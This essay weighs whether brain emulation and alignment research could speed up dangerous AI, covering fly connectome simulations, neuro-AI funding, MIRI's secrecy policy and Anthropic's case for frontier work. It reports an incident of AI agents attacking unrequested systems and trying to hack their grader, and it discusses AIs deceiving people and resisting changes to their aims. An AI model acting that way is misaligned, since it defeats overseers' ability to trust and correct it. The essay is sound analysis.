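Fly researchers have got further. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) present the Berkeley model of feeding and grooming in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They took the synapse counts from the connectome, used each neuron's predicted chemical transmitter to infer whether it excites or inhibits its targets, and gave every neuron the same electrical properties, taken from earlier work. They tuned only one number, the effect of a single synapse.

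Such a crude model predicts the behavior of real flies surprisingly well. The team used it to predict which of 106 cell types in the feeding area would, when activated, make a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it eats with. Then they activated each type in living flies using light. The model predicted that 11 types would work, and 10 did. Only 4 of the other 95 did. The wiring clearly mattered, because when the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, the signal from a taste of sugar reached the relevant motor neuron in only 1 of 100 simulations.

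The model missed a cell type called Phantom, which seems to act by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. This is probably because every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so a neuron that works by inhibiting others has nothing to inhibit. The model also missed a cell type that appears to rely on neuropeptides, signalling molecules whose effects a wiring diagram doesn't record.

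Shiu's model covers the brain but not the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Two newer maps, BANC from a female fly and MaleCNS from a male, cover both. MaleCNS has 166,700 neurons and 124 million synapses. Researchers can use these maps to follow a signal from the senses to the neurons that drive the muscles.

In November 2026, Muñoz Arias (*The cyborg fly*) ran both maps inside simulated bodies, using the same simple neuron model as Shiu and no training. Sugar made both flies extend the proboscis, and their legs pushed back when something pushed them. A dark disc growing in front of the male fly set off the signal for take-off, and stimulating certain neurons steered either fly in the air.

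But neither fly could walk. With six legs on the ground, they stepped without coordination and tipped over, and in free flight they lost their balance within a quarter of a second. To get walking and stable flight, Muñoz Arias had to add engineered controllers, which the simulated nervous system could then direct. The flies may have failed partly because their simulated nervous systems used synapse counts in place of real synapse strengths and left out plasticity, chemicals that adjust whole circuits, and most gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons). The simulated body may also differ too much from a fly's.

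### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, a video of a simulated fly drew millions of views. The fly walked to its food, stopped to clean off some dust, and then ate. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the chief executive of Eon Systems, the company behind the video, seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fly.

Eon Systems' own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more modest. It says the team, which included Shiu, used Shiu's brain model and existing walking controllers trained to imitate real flies. A few neurons in the brain model signalled when to turn, go forward or groom, and the team chose by hand how strongly each signal affected the body. A separate vision model, trained on a task, fed into the brain model but had little influence on what the fly did. The company acknowledges that learning,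 hunger and other internal states were largely missing.

Carboncopies, which works on brain emulation and presumably wants it to succeed, objected that a body already programmed to walk can make almost any input, even random numbers, look like behaviour. An experiment cited by Minnick and colleagues provides some evidence for this. In it, a worm's connectome, connected to a fly's body through a trained decoder, made the body walk like a fly. Carboncopies also noted that nobody had copied the memories of an individual fly. A film of a fly behaving normally is therefore poor evidence that anyone has emulated one.

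More videos appeared in September, when enthusiasts connected MaleCNS to video games. Mineault (2026) examined how they worked in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. The maker of the fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had said it was overtrained on one song and couldn't play others. In other cases, people had trained a controller on top of the connectome that was so flexible that the connectome was irrelevant. Researchers also combine connectomes with training. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a controller that uses the fly's wiring as its architecture and learned to move a body through training. It copies the structure of a brain, but much of its behavior comes from the training.

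Even without training, a simulation's performance can seem to depend more on the wiring than it does. In October, Minnick and colleagues reported that their simulated fly, built from the female map, found 95% of the odour sources in a set of obstacle courses. When they rewired the network at random, keeping each neuron's number of connections, it found 18%. This looked like strong evidence that the real wiring contains a way of navigating by smell.

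Muñoz Arias rebuilt the simulation and found that the navigation came from a rule the researchers had written by hand, which turned the fly according to which side smelled more strongly. The network supplied only one number, which set how hard the fly turned and whether it approached or avoided the smell. With that number fixed, the randomly rewired network found 22.9 of the 32 sources and the real one found 23.5. With the rule switched off, the real network found 1.9, about the same as wandering at random. The rebuilt fly never scored as well as the original, so the two simulations weren't identical, but the rebuild did reproduce the gap between real and random wiring when the number wasn't fixed. Minnick and colleagues had written that their tests didn't show that the connectome computed the turn.

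Their work on learning may be more relevant to partial emulations. They added one update rule, also by hand, which weakened a single class of synapse when a signal representing punishment arrived. All 20 simulated flies went to the odour before training, and none did afterwards. At first, the flies learned to avoid the odour even if the signal came without it, because about two-thirds of the model's memory cells were active all the time. In real flies, only 5 to 10% respond to a given smell. After the researchers cut the strength of another class of synapse to 15% of its original value, the flies learned to avoid the odour only if it had come with the signal. So researchers can give a brain model one realistic form of learning while most of its other update rules remain unknown.

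### Mice and humans

The successes with flies probably make emulating a mammal look closer than it is. Mineault points out that flies' brains are very similar from one fly to the next and that their wiring determines much of what they do. Learning matters more in a mammal's cortex, so a frozen model leaves out less of a fly than it would of a mouse or a person.

The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have corrected only a small part of the tracing. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain. Modellers have built detailed simulations of pieces of cortex, but they had to use algorithms to infer much of the wiring. These models can help test ideas about cortical circuits, but they don't reproduce a mouse.

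Researchers have fully corrected 104 of about 16,000 neurons in the human sample. Supercomputers have run networks of simplified neurons, nearly as many as a human brain has, to test whether the hardware could cope. Benson-Tilsen quotes Zanichelli and colleagues as expecting recordings of human brains at the level of single cells to remain permanently out of reach, for physical and ethical reasons.

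Zanichelli and colleagues propose to get round this by learning from small animals first. Researchers would measure the wiring, activity and chemistry of the same worm, fish or fly, work out how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure, and apply that knowledge to larger brains that they can scan but can't fully record. This seems a sensible way to make progress, but it would also produce general knowledge about how brains work well before anybody emulates a person. Benson-Tilsen doubts the approach will get as far as emulating a person, since their report's main example of predicting function from structure recovers a single electrical property and nothing about how neurons change over hours or days.

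### Could all the data arrive at once?

The male fly map fits Benson-Tilsen's alternative scenario, in which all the data arrive at the end, better than anything else so far. The map took ten years, including 44 person-years of human correction, and appeared in the journal *Cell* on 3 September 2026. Two days later, a graduate student had it flying in the video game Minecraft with help from GPT-6 Astra, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026).

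But even these results followed earlier progress. Researchers published maps of half of a fly's central brain in 2020 and of a complete female brain in 2024, and Zanichelli and colleagues already listed the male map in 2025. The tools have also improved steadily. The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects, and the amount of neural activity researchers can record at once has grown about a hundredfold since 2008.

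The September data contained only the wiring. It lacked the strengths of the synapses, most of the chemistry and the update rules, which is why simulated flies still fall over. Benson-Tilsen thinks brain emulation is better compared to the long effort to model a single living cell well enough to predict what it will do. The idea of a sudden jump instead treats the brain as a hard drive that is difficult to read but holds a program ready to be copied.

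A project to emulate a human brain would probably have to proceed in stages even with a perfect scanner. Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers who later find that they failed to record an important molecule can't go back for it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* therefore predicts initial results on the update rules, then at least one complete mouse emulation, before a human one, even if superintelligent AI does the work. On this schedule, researchers would gain the most general knowledge about how brains learn at the start of the project, before they could copy a particular person.

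The evidence strongly supports the premise of gradual progress, since every existing model of a brain is partial. There is much less evidence that partial models are powerful. The best one simulates a fly tasting sugar but can't simulate it walking, and researchers have made the least progress on what would matter most, which is how a mammal's neurons learn over hours and days.

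## Would partial emulations speed up dangerous AI?

A simulated fly that can't walk isn't dangerous. Benson-Tilsen worries about a later stage, when a project has a working model of something more important, such as a piece of cortex (the outer layer of the brain, which mammals use for perception, memory and planning), and other people learn how to make one.

### The enlarged mouse cortex

One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post thought that a sensible project would emulate a fly first, then a mouse, then perhaps a small primate, and that a mouse emulation would be safe however long it ran. Benson-Tilsen answered that his concern was what somebody else might do while the project worked its way up to a human brain. They could take the mouse emulation, or build another by similar methods, multiply its cortex many times over and train the result. Even if a mouse's cortex wasn't enough, he argued,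 the project would still have to move on to a small primate and then a chimpanzee. He found it hard to believe that nobody could enlarge and train any of these into something superhuman.

A project might discover how a patch of cortex responds to signals and how its connections change with experience. Another group might then get the code or hire someone who worked on it, and Benson-Tilsen thinks that even confident knowledge that something is possible tends to spread. That group could build a bigger version and train it on profitable work, such as writing software. The training would reward useful work whether or not the system thinks like a mouse or a person, so the system could become very capable without becoming humanlike.

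Enlarging the mouse cortex is the most doubtful step. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's, and nobody knows how to arrange a mouse cortex enlarged by that much. If Byrnes is right that the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, this may not matter much, because the algorithm could organise the extra neurons as it learned. If a mammal's abilities depend more on the wiring it inherits, an enlarged mouse cortex might achieve very little despite its high cost. Nobody can test this yet, because there is no working emulation of a mouse cortex.

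An emulation project could also start doing this itself, without outsiders. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* mentions two fly-brain models from 2024 whose builders set some of the parameters by training, one to match the fly's overall behaviour and the other to do well at a task. Benson-Tilsen imagines researchers using the same shortcut on a human brain. They might get a program that is just like a person for thirty seconds and then slowly drifts, because its way of learning came from the training rather than from human neurons. AI developers would also learn from this how to do the same.

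### Would it inherit human kindness?

The same commenter thought that if a chimpanzee emulation did somehow become a superintelligence, it would probably be much better aligned than one that grew out of a language model. Benson-Tilsen thought this missed the point, because whoever took the emulation's parts could train them into something else.

*Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* offers a more developed version of the commenter's hope. It disputes the claim that AGI reverse-engineered from the brain is inherently more dangerous than other kinds. If engineers copy the essential computations of human thought, knowledge of human behaviour becomes a reasonable guide to what the machine will do, which it wouldn't be for a design unlike the brain. The paper also suggests that the drives that make people sociable may be essential to developing human cognitive abilities. For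 example, a child with no interest in other people would have trouble learning to talk. If that holds for machines, developers couldn't get the intelligence without some of the sociability.

Benson-Tilsen thinks it very unlikely that humaneness and effectiveness are so tightly coupled that anything useful a project made would basically be a human. Byrnes's account of the brain supports him. If the cortex does the learning and thousands of small groups of neurons elsewhere supply the drives, a developer who wants only the learning can leave the drives out. Language models have also become very capable without anything obviously like a need for company, but they aren't a clean test because they learned from text written by people who had that need.

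One of the people who wrote the paper has since given up on this approach as a way to align AGI, even fairly human-like AGI. The AI would probably lack human social instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer, and humans aren't reliably well behaved outside the societies that keep them in check. The paper's point about prediction still seems fair for a machine that copies human drives along with human learning, but the enlarged mouse cortex wouldn't be such a machine.

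### Who wants the results?

Thomas Reardon, who created the project that became Internet Explorer and later earned a doctorate in neuroscience, founded Flourish in 2025 with Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), citing Wired, reports that the company is valued at $2.5 billion and that Bezos provided about a fifth of the round. Flourish presents its work as a way to save energy. It says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain to process information, and it hopes to cut this by more than a factor of ten.

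To do so, Flourish plans a neuroscience laboratory with its own electron microscopes, which will study cortical columns, small structures of neurons that many neuroscientists believe are important for processing information. According to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*, the company uses connectomics to design AI architectures and leaves the chips to others. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years, and before then it wants to put a "model that can learn continuously" on consumer devices. It doesn't seem to have announced any results since June, which is unsurprising given that timeline.

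The Astera Institute, a Californian foundation, has committed more than $600 million over a decade to a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, who is known for her work on how the brain recognises faces (Astera, 2025). Her team will record large numbers of neurons, try to work out how they encode information, then write patterns of activity into the brain to test whether these produce the predicted perceptions. Astera wants the findings to shape its AI research.

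In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, Astera co-founder McCaleb (2026) promised the AI side its own budget of over $1 billion in the coming decade, but didn't make clear whether this includes the $600 million. He thinks current AI can't keep hold of a goal through long and complicated plans, learn continuously from experience, manage with as few examples as a person could, or cope reliably with situations unlike its training data. According to Astera's *Neuro-AI*, the team measures its progress on tasks where humans still do much better than the best AI.

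So there are already well-funded groups whose purpose is to find useful algorithms in the brain and put them into machines. They fit Benson-Tilsen's description almost exactly, although Astera hopes that the result will be safer as well as more capable. Astera also favours open science, and McCaleb argues that progress on AGI is better served by distributed work than by "locking insights away". If Tsao's team discovers something powerful, nobody will need to leak it. (Byrnes, who is more worried about brain-like AI than almost anyone, works for Astera too.)

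None of this means that the brain has anything to offer them.

### What neuroscience has given AI so far

The oldest case of neuroscience advancing AI is probably still the most important. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a simple switch that adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. Artificial neural networks descend from this idea. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) quotes the historian Matthew Cobb, who calls the original framework "complete rubbish" because nervous systems aren't wired like that. This partial model was very inaccurate and still useful to AI, which is a reason to doubt that partial emulations will be too inaccurate to matter.

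Another case comes from vision. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge in one place, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere in a wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a pattern-recognition program with alternating layers of units modelled on these two kinds of cell. Other researchers developed the design into convolutional networks and trained them on labelled pictures. By 2012 a large convolutional network was far better than its rivals at recognising objects in photographs.

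This is the closest real precedent for Benson-Tilsen's mechanism. Engineers took a rough model of a piece of cortex, made it bigger and trained it to be useful. The result can sort photographs but is nothing like a cat. The process took about fifty years, and most of the later progress came from faster computers, more data and better training methods.

The US government has tried to use brain research to speed up AI. IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, put $100 million into a programme called MICrONS. According to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*, three teams were to reverse-engineer a cubic millimetre of brain and use what they learned to improve machine learning. IARPA's *MICrONS* says the agency wanted to close the gap between human analysts and automatic pattern recognition, because people can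 learn a pattern from a few examples and recognise it despite distortion and noise.

The programme produced a map of mouse visual cortex that is still the largest of its kind. The Allen Institute's *Attempting the impossible* credits the map to more than 150 researchers, who finished it in 2025. It was a great success for neuroscience, but no widely used AI method seems to have come out of it. Meanwhile, AI companies trained larger networks on more data, which closed much of the gap that IARPA cared about.

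Dileep George's work at his company Vicarious is a smaller example. He used ideas from the brain to build a system that broke CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites use to keep out bots. McCaleb says it needed about as few examples as a person would. The result was impressive, but most of the field went on scaling up ordinary networks.

Researchers describe neuroscience's influence on AI differently depending on which part of the history they have in mind. Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, call neuroscience an important driver of progress in AI. They include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the founders of deep learning, though the paper is also an appeal for funding. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, write that recent work in the two fields has been only loosely connected. Terrence Sejnowski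 co-wrote both papers, and their claims are compatible because AI's major borrowings from neuroscience came early. An essay in The Transmitter, *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, expects AI to keep moving away from neuroscience. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start* (2026), an interview with the computational neuroscientist David Sussillo, leaves more room for AI to learn from the brain in the long term.

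### Does the thin record count against the argument?

Benson-Tilsen agrees that little has flowed from neuroscience to AI, but says his case doesn't depend on it. He explains that neuroscience is hard and hasn't got very far, so there has been little to take. He claims that if a project got close to a true human emulation, it would already have made powerful parts of the brain much easier for others to copy. No project has come near that point.

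This answer is fair but a bit too convenient. If every failure to borrow from the brain only shows that neuroscience hasn't advanced far enough, no evidence could count against him until somebody had nearly finished an emulation, and by then it would be too late to use that evidence.

The record still provides some evidence. If Benson-Tilsen is right, AI should have borrowed most from the parts of the brain that scientists understood first. Convolutional networks mildly support this, because they came from research on the early stages of vision, which were among the first parts understood. MICrONS is mild evidence against it. It gave AI researchers far more detail about cortex than Fukushima had, and they seem to have gained less from it. But it mapped the wiring and recorded activity without tracking how the connections change as an animal learns, so it probably didn't test the kind of knowledge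 that Benson-Tilsen fears most.

A proper test would need those update rules. Suppose neuroscientists worked out and published how synapses in the cortex change over hours and days. If well-funded AI developers then spent several years trying to use the rules and got nothing better than their existing methods, Benson-Tilsen's case would be seriously weakened. If a network using the rules learned a new skill from a tenth as many examples as existing methods need, the case would be much stronger. Flourish and Astera may end up running this experiment whether or not anyone is trying to emulate a person, but a positive result would itself be the dangerous event.

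### Snapshots and learning rules

Byrnes objects more specifically that there is little left to learn about the cortex that a brain-mapping project would discover first. Scientists have published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and catalogued which genes are active in every type of cell there. The same patterns of wiring recur throughout the cortex, so small laboratories have usually measured them long before a large project comes along. He says it is already too late to prevent many of the things Benson-Tilsen fears.

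Byrnes also points out that a connectome is a snapshot, which might in principle reveal what an animal has learned but not how it learns. He thinks only knowing how it learns would help anyone build dangerous AI. Language models are already extremely good at applying existing knowledge, so more of it would add little. This is one reason he thinks mapping connections could be safe, though a full emulation project would also need the rules by which those connections change.

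Another objection comes from the commenter who discussed the mouse, who noted that researchers can already inspect every signal inside an AI system and read all its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. This hasn't brought them much closer to a theory of intelligence, and a complete recording of a brain might be just as baffling. That seems plausible, but the mechanism could work without a theory. Developers routinely take language models with public weights, train them further and build products on them without understanding how they work inside. If a piece of emulated cortex could learn, people could use it in the same way.

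Byrnes expects emulation without understanding to be hopelessly slow. He says that a computer simulating every transistor in a chip can't run even Pong, a video game from 1972, at full speed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* similarly predicts that finished emulations will never compete with purpose-built AI for cognitive work, and neither will distilled emulations, which are smaller networks trained to imitate the full one.

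These points make it less likely that anyone will build dangerous AI by running stolen emulations of brain tissue. But the emulation plan could still speed up dangerous AI, because if copying a brain without understanding it is hopeless, a project that succeeds must have learned a great deal about how brains work. That knowledge would be more useful to AI developers than the project's code. Developers could keep the brain's learning rule, drop the biological detail and write a version that runs efficiently on ordinary chips.

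### What can brains do that AI still can't?

AI companies don't seem to need any of this. The commenter called the problem of leaks "mostly moot" because a complete ban on AI research would remove it, and without a ban the companies will build superintelligence anyway. Benson-Tilsen replied that emulation is only worth pursuing if brains can do something important that AI can't, and that this same ability would leak.

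How well this reply works depends on what AI still can't do. Benson-Tilsen's example is an emulated person's ability to increase their intelligence quickly by modifying themselves. That ability already looks less distinctive, since AI systems now do a growing share of the research on their successors. Some items on McCaleb's list from February are also now doubtful. By December 2026, AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so it is no longer safe to say that they can't carry out long plans. AI has also proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades, which weakens Byrnes's claim that language models mostly apply what people already know.

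Other gaps between language models and brains have lasted longer. Fellous and colleagues describe a language model as having only two timescales: a long, expensive training period, and then use, during which its weights don't change. When researchers try to let a model keep learning, it tends to get worse at what it learned before. People store new memories each night during sleep with little damage to old ones. Developers can give a model notes to consult, but a model that relied entirely on notes would not improve much with practice, just as a new employee wouldn't.

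Investors will also still pay a lot for AI that can learn from few examples. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a company less than a year old that raised $1 billion in October to train AI with less data and computing power. Byrnes argues in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that some language model enthusiasts are so impressed by what the models can do that they overlook how much room for improvement remains.

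So Benson-Tilsen's reply holds up, but for a narrower set of abilities than he might like. Brains still seem better than AI at learning from a little experience and retaining what they learn. The slow update rules make this possible. An emulation would need those rules to think for longer than a few minutes, and AI companies would very much like to have something similar.

An AI company could find its own method of continual learning next year, without studying the brain. Partial emulations would then add much less to the danger, but an emulated person would also have lost one of the few advantages over AI that might have made emulation worthwhile. If AI companies instead stay stuck on this problem for a decade, a published account of how the cortex learns could give them the method they lack.

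## Why might alignment research have to advance AI capabilities?

People who work on alignment generally don't want to help anyone build a more powerful AI, but there are two arguments that they can't avoid it. The argument from understanding is that nobody can align a mind without knowing how intelligence works, and that this knowledge also helps to build one. The argument from access is that the failures that matter most appear only in capable systems, so researchers need such systems to study. Someone could accept either argument and reject the other. A mathematician who never trains a model might still discover something that helps to build AGI, and an engineer might learn how a powerful model misbehaves without learning why it is intelligent.

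### The argument from understanding

Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, made the case in MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. He starts from evolution, which produced human intelligence with no model of what it was doing. It selected for genes that spread, but people want things that only roughly match that criterion, which is why they like ice cream and use birth control. Soares thinks AI developers could reach AGI in a similar way, by training systems until something works, and find that the result aims at something other than what they trained it for.

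He argues that to prevent this, they would need to know what it means for a system to aim at something, and that nobody's concepts are good enough yet. He calls the remedy "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, when he was ten, he was confused about what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. Later mathematicians worked out better concepts that any student can now learn.

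Soares offers two comparisons for how such an advance might affect capabilities. One is interval arithmetic, a method of calculation that tracks errors. If a number lies between 3.9 and 4.1, for example, the computer works out that its square root lies between about 1.97 and 2.03. Inventing this took careful thought, but it doesn't make calculations faster. If alignment theory turns out to be similar, MIRI should publish as widely as possible.

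The other comparison is probability theory. An engineer can build a program that recognises cats without thinking much about probability, but probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning. If alignment theory is more like probability theory, publishing it could open up new lines of capabilities research. Soares doesn't know which comparison fits, and he says it is very hard to predict what ideas an insight will lead to five or ten years later.

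Benson-Tilsen says that alignment research must pass through results that capabilities researchers could use, while Soares finds it only "quite plausible" that it will. If developers can reach AGI without understanding it, as Soares fears, they don't need the theory, and it can do harm only by getting them there sooner. He accepts that new theory has little time left to influence capabilities if deep learning is already close to AGI. That seemed like one possibility among several in 2018 and looks much more likely now, so publishing theory is probably less dangerous than it was, but the theory also has less time to help.

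### The argument from access

The best-known statement of this argument is *Core views on AI safety* (2023), by the AI company Anthropic. It argues that safety researchers need to study large models directly because small ones are too different. Some of the worst problems, such as an AI that successfully deceives people, may arise only near human level. Some safety methods also require a capable model. In debate, AIs argue opposing sides of a question in front of a judge, and researchers can't learn much about the method from a model too weak to argue. Researchers also need to see how each method's results change as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work on large models will produce convincing evidence of the danger.

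Anthropic acknowledged that research motivated by safety might speed up dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the best ones. As a compromise, it kept most of its capabilities research unpublished. It also trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research, and did not begin releasing Claude until public models had nearly caught up.

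A university researcher can study a capable model that somebody else has released, so needing access to a model doesn't always mean needing to build one. Anthropic argues, however, that the work requires an institution that can handle large models and puts safety first, and that such an institution needs practice in applying safety research to real systems. In *The Checklist*, a plan for succeeding at AI safety, Anthropic's Sam Bowman writes that the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. He lists a shortage of computing power and a botched training run as threats to that work, so on this view the safety work requires continuing work on capabilities.

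The argument's value depends on how hard alignment is. Anthropic describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are already largely enough, so safety researchers would lose little by staying behind the frontier. Access to frontier models helps most in the intermediate scenario, where alignment is hard but experiments can solve it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system broadly smarter than people, and the company's job would be to prove this and warn others. But Anthropic concedes that the pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful AI exists, and by then its own work would have helped bring that AI closer. Critics also point out that a company that expects larger models to surprise it has a reason not to build them quickly.

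In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the same argument to support slowing down. He says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk.

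One of his reasons for concern is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Theorists had warned for years that an AI might cheat its own scoring, but nobody could study a swarm of agents doing it until agents were capable enough to try. The incident therefore supports the argument from access. It also shows that researchers may get their evidence from an accident.

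If current models really are a gold mine, the argument gives much less reason to build stronger ones soon. Some failures will presumably appear only in stronger systems, but researchers can learn a great deal from the present ones first. Amodei still wants Anthropic to stay at the front. In November he defended this on somewhat different grounds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that a leading company can pull its competitors towards safer practices because they copy whatever attracts staff and customers. He admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also disclosed a training delay at the company.

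Anthropic's current case for building frontier models rests on influence as well as access. The influence might be real, but alignment researchers don't need it to make discoveries.

Some safety work does have to wait. In *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, Byrnes uses the term "endgame safety" for work that people do only when they already have powerful AGI algorithms, or are just about to. For example, they could go through the source code line by line and ask what would happen if each line had a bug, which nobody can do before the code exists. But planning to do this work once the code exists is no reason to develop the code sooner.

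### Sharing results or keeping them private

Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment researchers face a dilemma when they discover something that would help to build AGI. If they share it, people working on capabilities will use it. If they keep it private, only their own small group can use it to work on alignment, and he thinks that problem is too hard for a small group to solve.

Benson-Tilsen now thinks the logical induction paper he co-wrote probably shouldn't have been published, but MIRI took care before publishing it. In MIRI's 2018 update, Salamon recalls that the organisation "tried paranoidly" to make sure the result wasn't dangerous, even though it involved no practical engineering. Soares added that machine learning researchers weren't using it. Benson-Tilsen doesn't name an AI system that has used it since. He and MIRI seem to differ mainly about how much risk is acceptable, which suggests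 that careful people can disagree about whether to publish the same result.

MIRI then tried keeping its work private. Under the policy it announced in 2018, most new results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. Soares gave the fear of leaks as one reason. He also said that researchers who worried about helping capabilities had begun to avoid having certain ideas at all, and that they reported thinking more freely at MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would get out.

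MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit and judge new researchers, get criticism from outsiders and persuade donors that its work was worth funding. It also expected that researchers elsewhere would be unable to build on its unpublished results. The policy allowed exceptions. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, Evan Hubinger, a new researcher there, wrote that he and MIRI had agreed to make one for his research agenda. MIRI's Rob Bensinger commented under the post that, as he understood the policy, work should be public if everyone involved thinks it obviously should be.

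Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the secret research Soares was most excited about had "largely failed". The project had looked for a new foundation for AI that would be easier to understand and align than the usual training methods. Soares didn't know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. The work was also going too slowly, given how soon he thought AGI might arrive. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the work.

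This only weakly supports Benson-Tilsen's claim that isolated groups fail, because Soares didn't blame secrecy and researchers who published everything hadn't solved alignment either. A better argument for the claim is that important ideas in new fields often come from people nobody would have put on a list of trusted insiders. Einstein was a patent clerk, and he couldn't have made his discoveries if physicists had circulated their work privately.

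Soares replies that small communities have often made this kind of progress. His main example is Michael Faraday, who discovered much of how electricity and magnetism behave but couldn't put it into mathematics. James Clerk Maxwell later did so in a few equations. However, Maxwell relied on Faraday's published work. If Faraday had kept his results private by default, Maxwell might have had nothing to formalise, so the example counts against MIRI's nondisclosure policy at least as much as for it.

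MIRI has since moved most of its effort to policy and communications. MIRI (2024) notes in a footnote that Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, think people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their current intelligence. They would rather make humans smarter first, for instance by uploading them, and have those people solve alignment. Others at MIRI were more hopeful about research. But two people who had led the effort to do alignment research safely had come to prefer brain emulation, which Benson-Tilsen believes has the same problem.

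### Would somebody need the result anyway?

Byrnes thinks researchers can often avoid the dilemma by choosing the right problems. His test is whether somebody would need the result to build AGI anyway.

Byrnes says it is a mistake for alignment researchers to publish an essential ingredient of AGI so that others can use it to find a good idea for alignment. Since nobody can build AGI without that ingredient, somebody else will discover it before AGI arrives, and people can work on the alignment idea then. Publishing early mostly gives AI developers a head start. But AI developers may never look for results that aren't needed for AGI, so alignment researchers have to look for those.

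Byrnes's main example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to get more of it. He separates the reward function, which determines what earns a reward, from the algorithm that learns to maximise it. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he uses the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. If it gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing, it becomes very good at winning. If somebody swaps the signs, the same algorithm becomes very good at losing. The reward function is a tiny part of the code, but it determines what the system ends up trying to do, and changing it doesn't show anyone how to build a better learning algorithm.

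Choosing a good reward is still hard. A developer who penalises an AI for lying can apply the penalty only when somebody detects the lie, so in practice it is a penalty for getting caught. Byrnes says nobody knows which reward would make a powerful AI care about people. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI study how the cortex learns and mostly ignore the innate drives, which come largely from the hypothalamus and brainstem. He would like to know how the brain's reward function sometimes produces compassion.

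The test is a good one, but a result can be unnecessary for AGI and still speed it up, as Soares's comparison with probability theory shows. Byrnes answers that work on the reward function usually doesn't help build AGI at all. This seems right for work on making an AI compassionate, but less so for work on rewards in general. Companies already use human feedback to decide what to reward in language models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this has economic value, though it also counts the method as safety research.

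Waiting for others to discover X also uses up time that alignment research may need. Some of this research has to happen in order, and adding people won't speed it up. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is 20 years away and others would publish X in five years. That leaves 15 years to work on Y. If publishing X now brings AGI forward by three years, Y gets 17 years instead of 15, but every other alignment project gets 17 instead of 20. Publishing might be worthwhile if Y is the slowest part of the whole problem. In most other cases Byrnes's advice holds.

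### Reflective stability

Benson-Tilsen agrees that research on reward functions is probably safe and that somebody should do it, but he doesn't expect it to work, "partly because it's safe to work on". He thinks research that avoids the core of how intelligence works will miss the problems that come from that core, such as reflective stability, which is whether a mind keeps its aims as it changes itself.

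The simplest argument that a mind would keep its aims involves Gandhi. If somebody offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want anyone killed and can foresee that he would kill people if he took it. Similarly, an AI that chooses actions by their expected consequences has a reason to reject changes to its aims. MIRI credits this argument with helping to show that an aligned AI is possible in theory.

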